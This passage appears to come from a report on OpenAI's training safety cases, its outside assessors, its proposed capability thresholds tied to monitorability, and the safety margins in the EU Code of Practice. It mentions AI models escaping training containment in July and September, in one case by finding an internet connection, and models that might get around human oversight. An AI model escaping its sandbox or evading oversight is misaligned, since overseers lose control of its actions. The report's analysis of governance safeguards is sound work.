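The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the proposal, a second team member would write a dissenting report on each safety case, looking for flaws and independently estimating the risk. The training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the argument, and staff would have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermined that argument.

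OpenAI's proposal improves on a single team approving its own work, because the dissenting report makes someone responsible for finding assumptions that everyone else has overlooked. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to finish the training run, whereas Barnett and Thiergart wanted outside experts to judge the assumptions. Under the proposal, outsiders could check the safety case but not stop the training.

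Such a review has to cope with events like the September escape, when the model found an internet connection. A safety case that assumed it had none would have become invalid. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days afterwards, and published its proposal eight days after the escape.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It was training frontier models without live internet access, and said the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not depend on sandboxing alone. Outsiders cannot judge whether the arguments in the safety cases are good without seeing them.

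Outside assessors may help with this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo plans to place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

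In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, says that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company could deploy it more widely among its own staff. Lehane also called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

### Thresholds and margins in shared rules

In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. The requirements for the lowest level would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI had found that more capable models are harder to monitor. At that level, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models before making them more capable.

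OpenAI favours setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Measuring perplexity doesn't require anyone to prompt the model through a complicated task. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

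The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already requires companies that sign its safety chapter to allow a margin for this kind of uncertainty. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance how they will judge whether a severe risk is acceptable. They usually do this by setting levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and they must include the safety margin when they compare the model with these levels.

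The margin must allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and safeguards that someone bypasses or disables. A company that reports a low score from one weak test and leaves no room for error would not meet the Code's requirements.

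The Code calls for an "appropriate" margin without specifying its width. A laboratory can set its guard band at twice the standard uncertainty because it has measured that uncertainty. Nobody has a comparable figure for most tests of dangerous capabilities, so a fixed number in the Code might have suggested false precision. But without a fixed number, two companies could test equally capable models, choose different margins and reach opposite decisions while both claiming to follow the Code.

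Companies must justify their choice to the EU's AI Office in a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the margins, and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is close to what Barnett and Thiergart proposed, and it makes the conclusion limited and able to expire. However, the public may see only a summary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models subject to these European rules. Its process for assessing and reducing severe risks applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. The company's training safety cases cover an earlier stage, when the July and September escapes took place.
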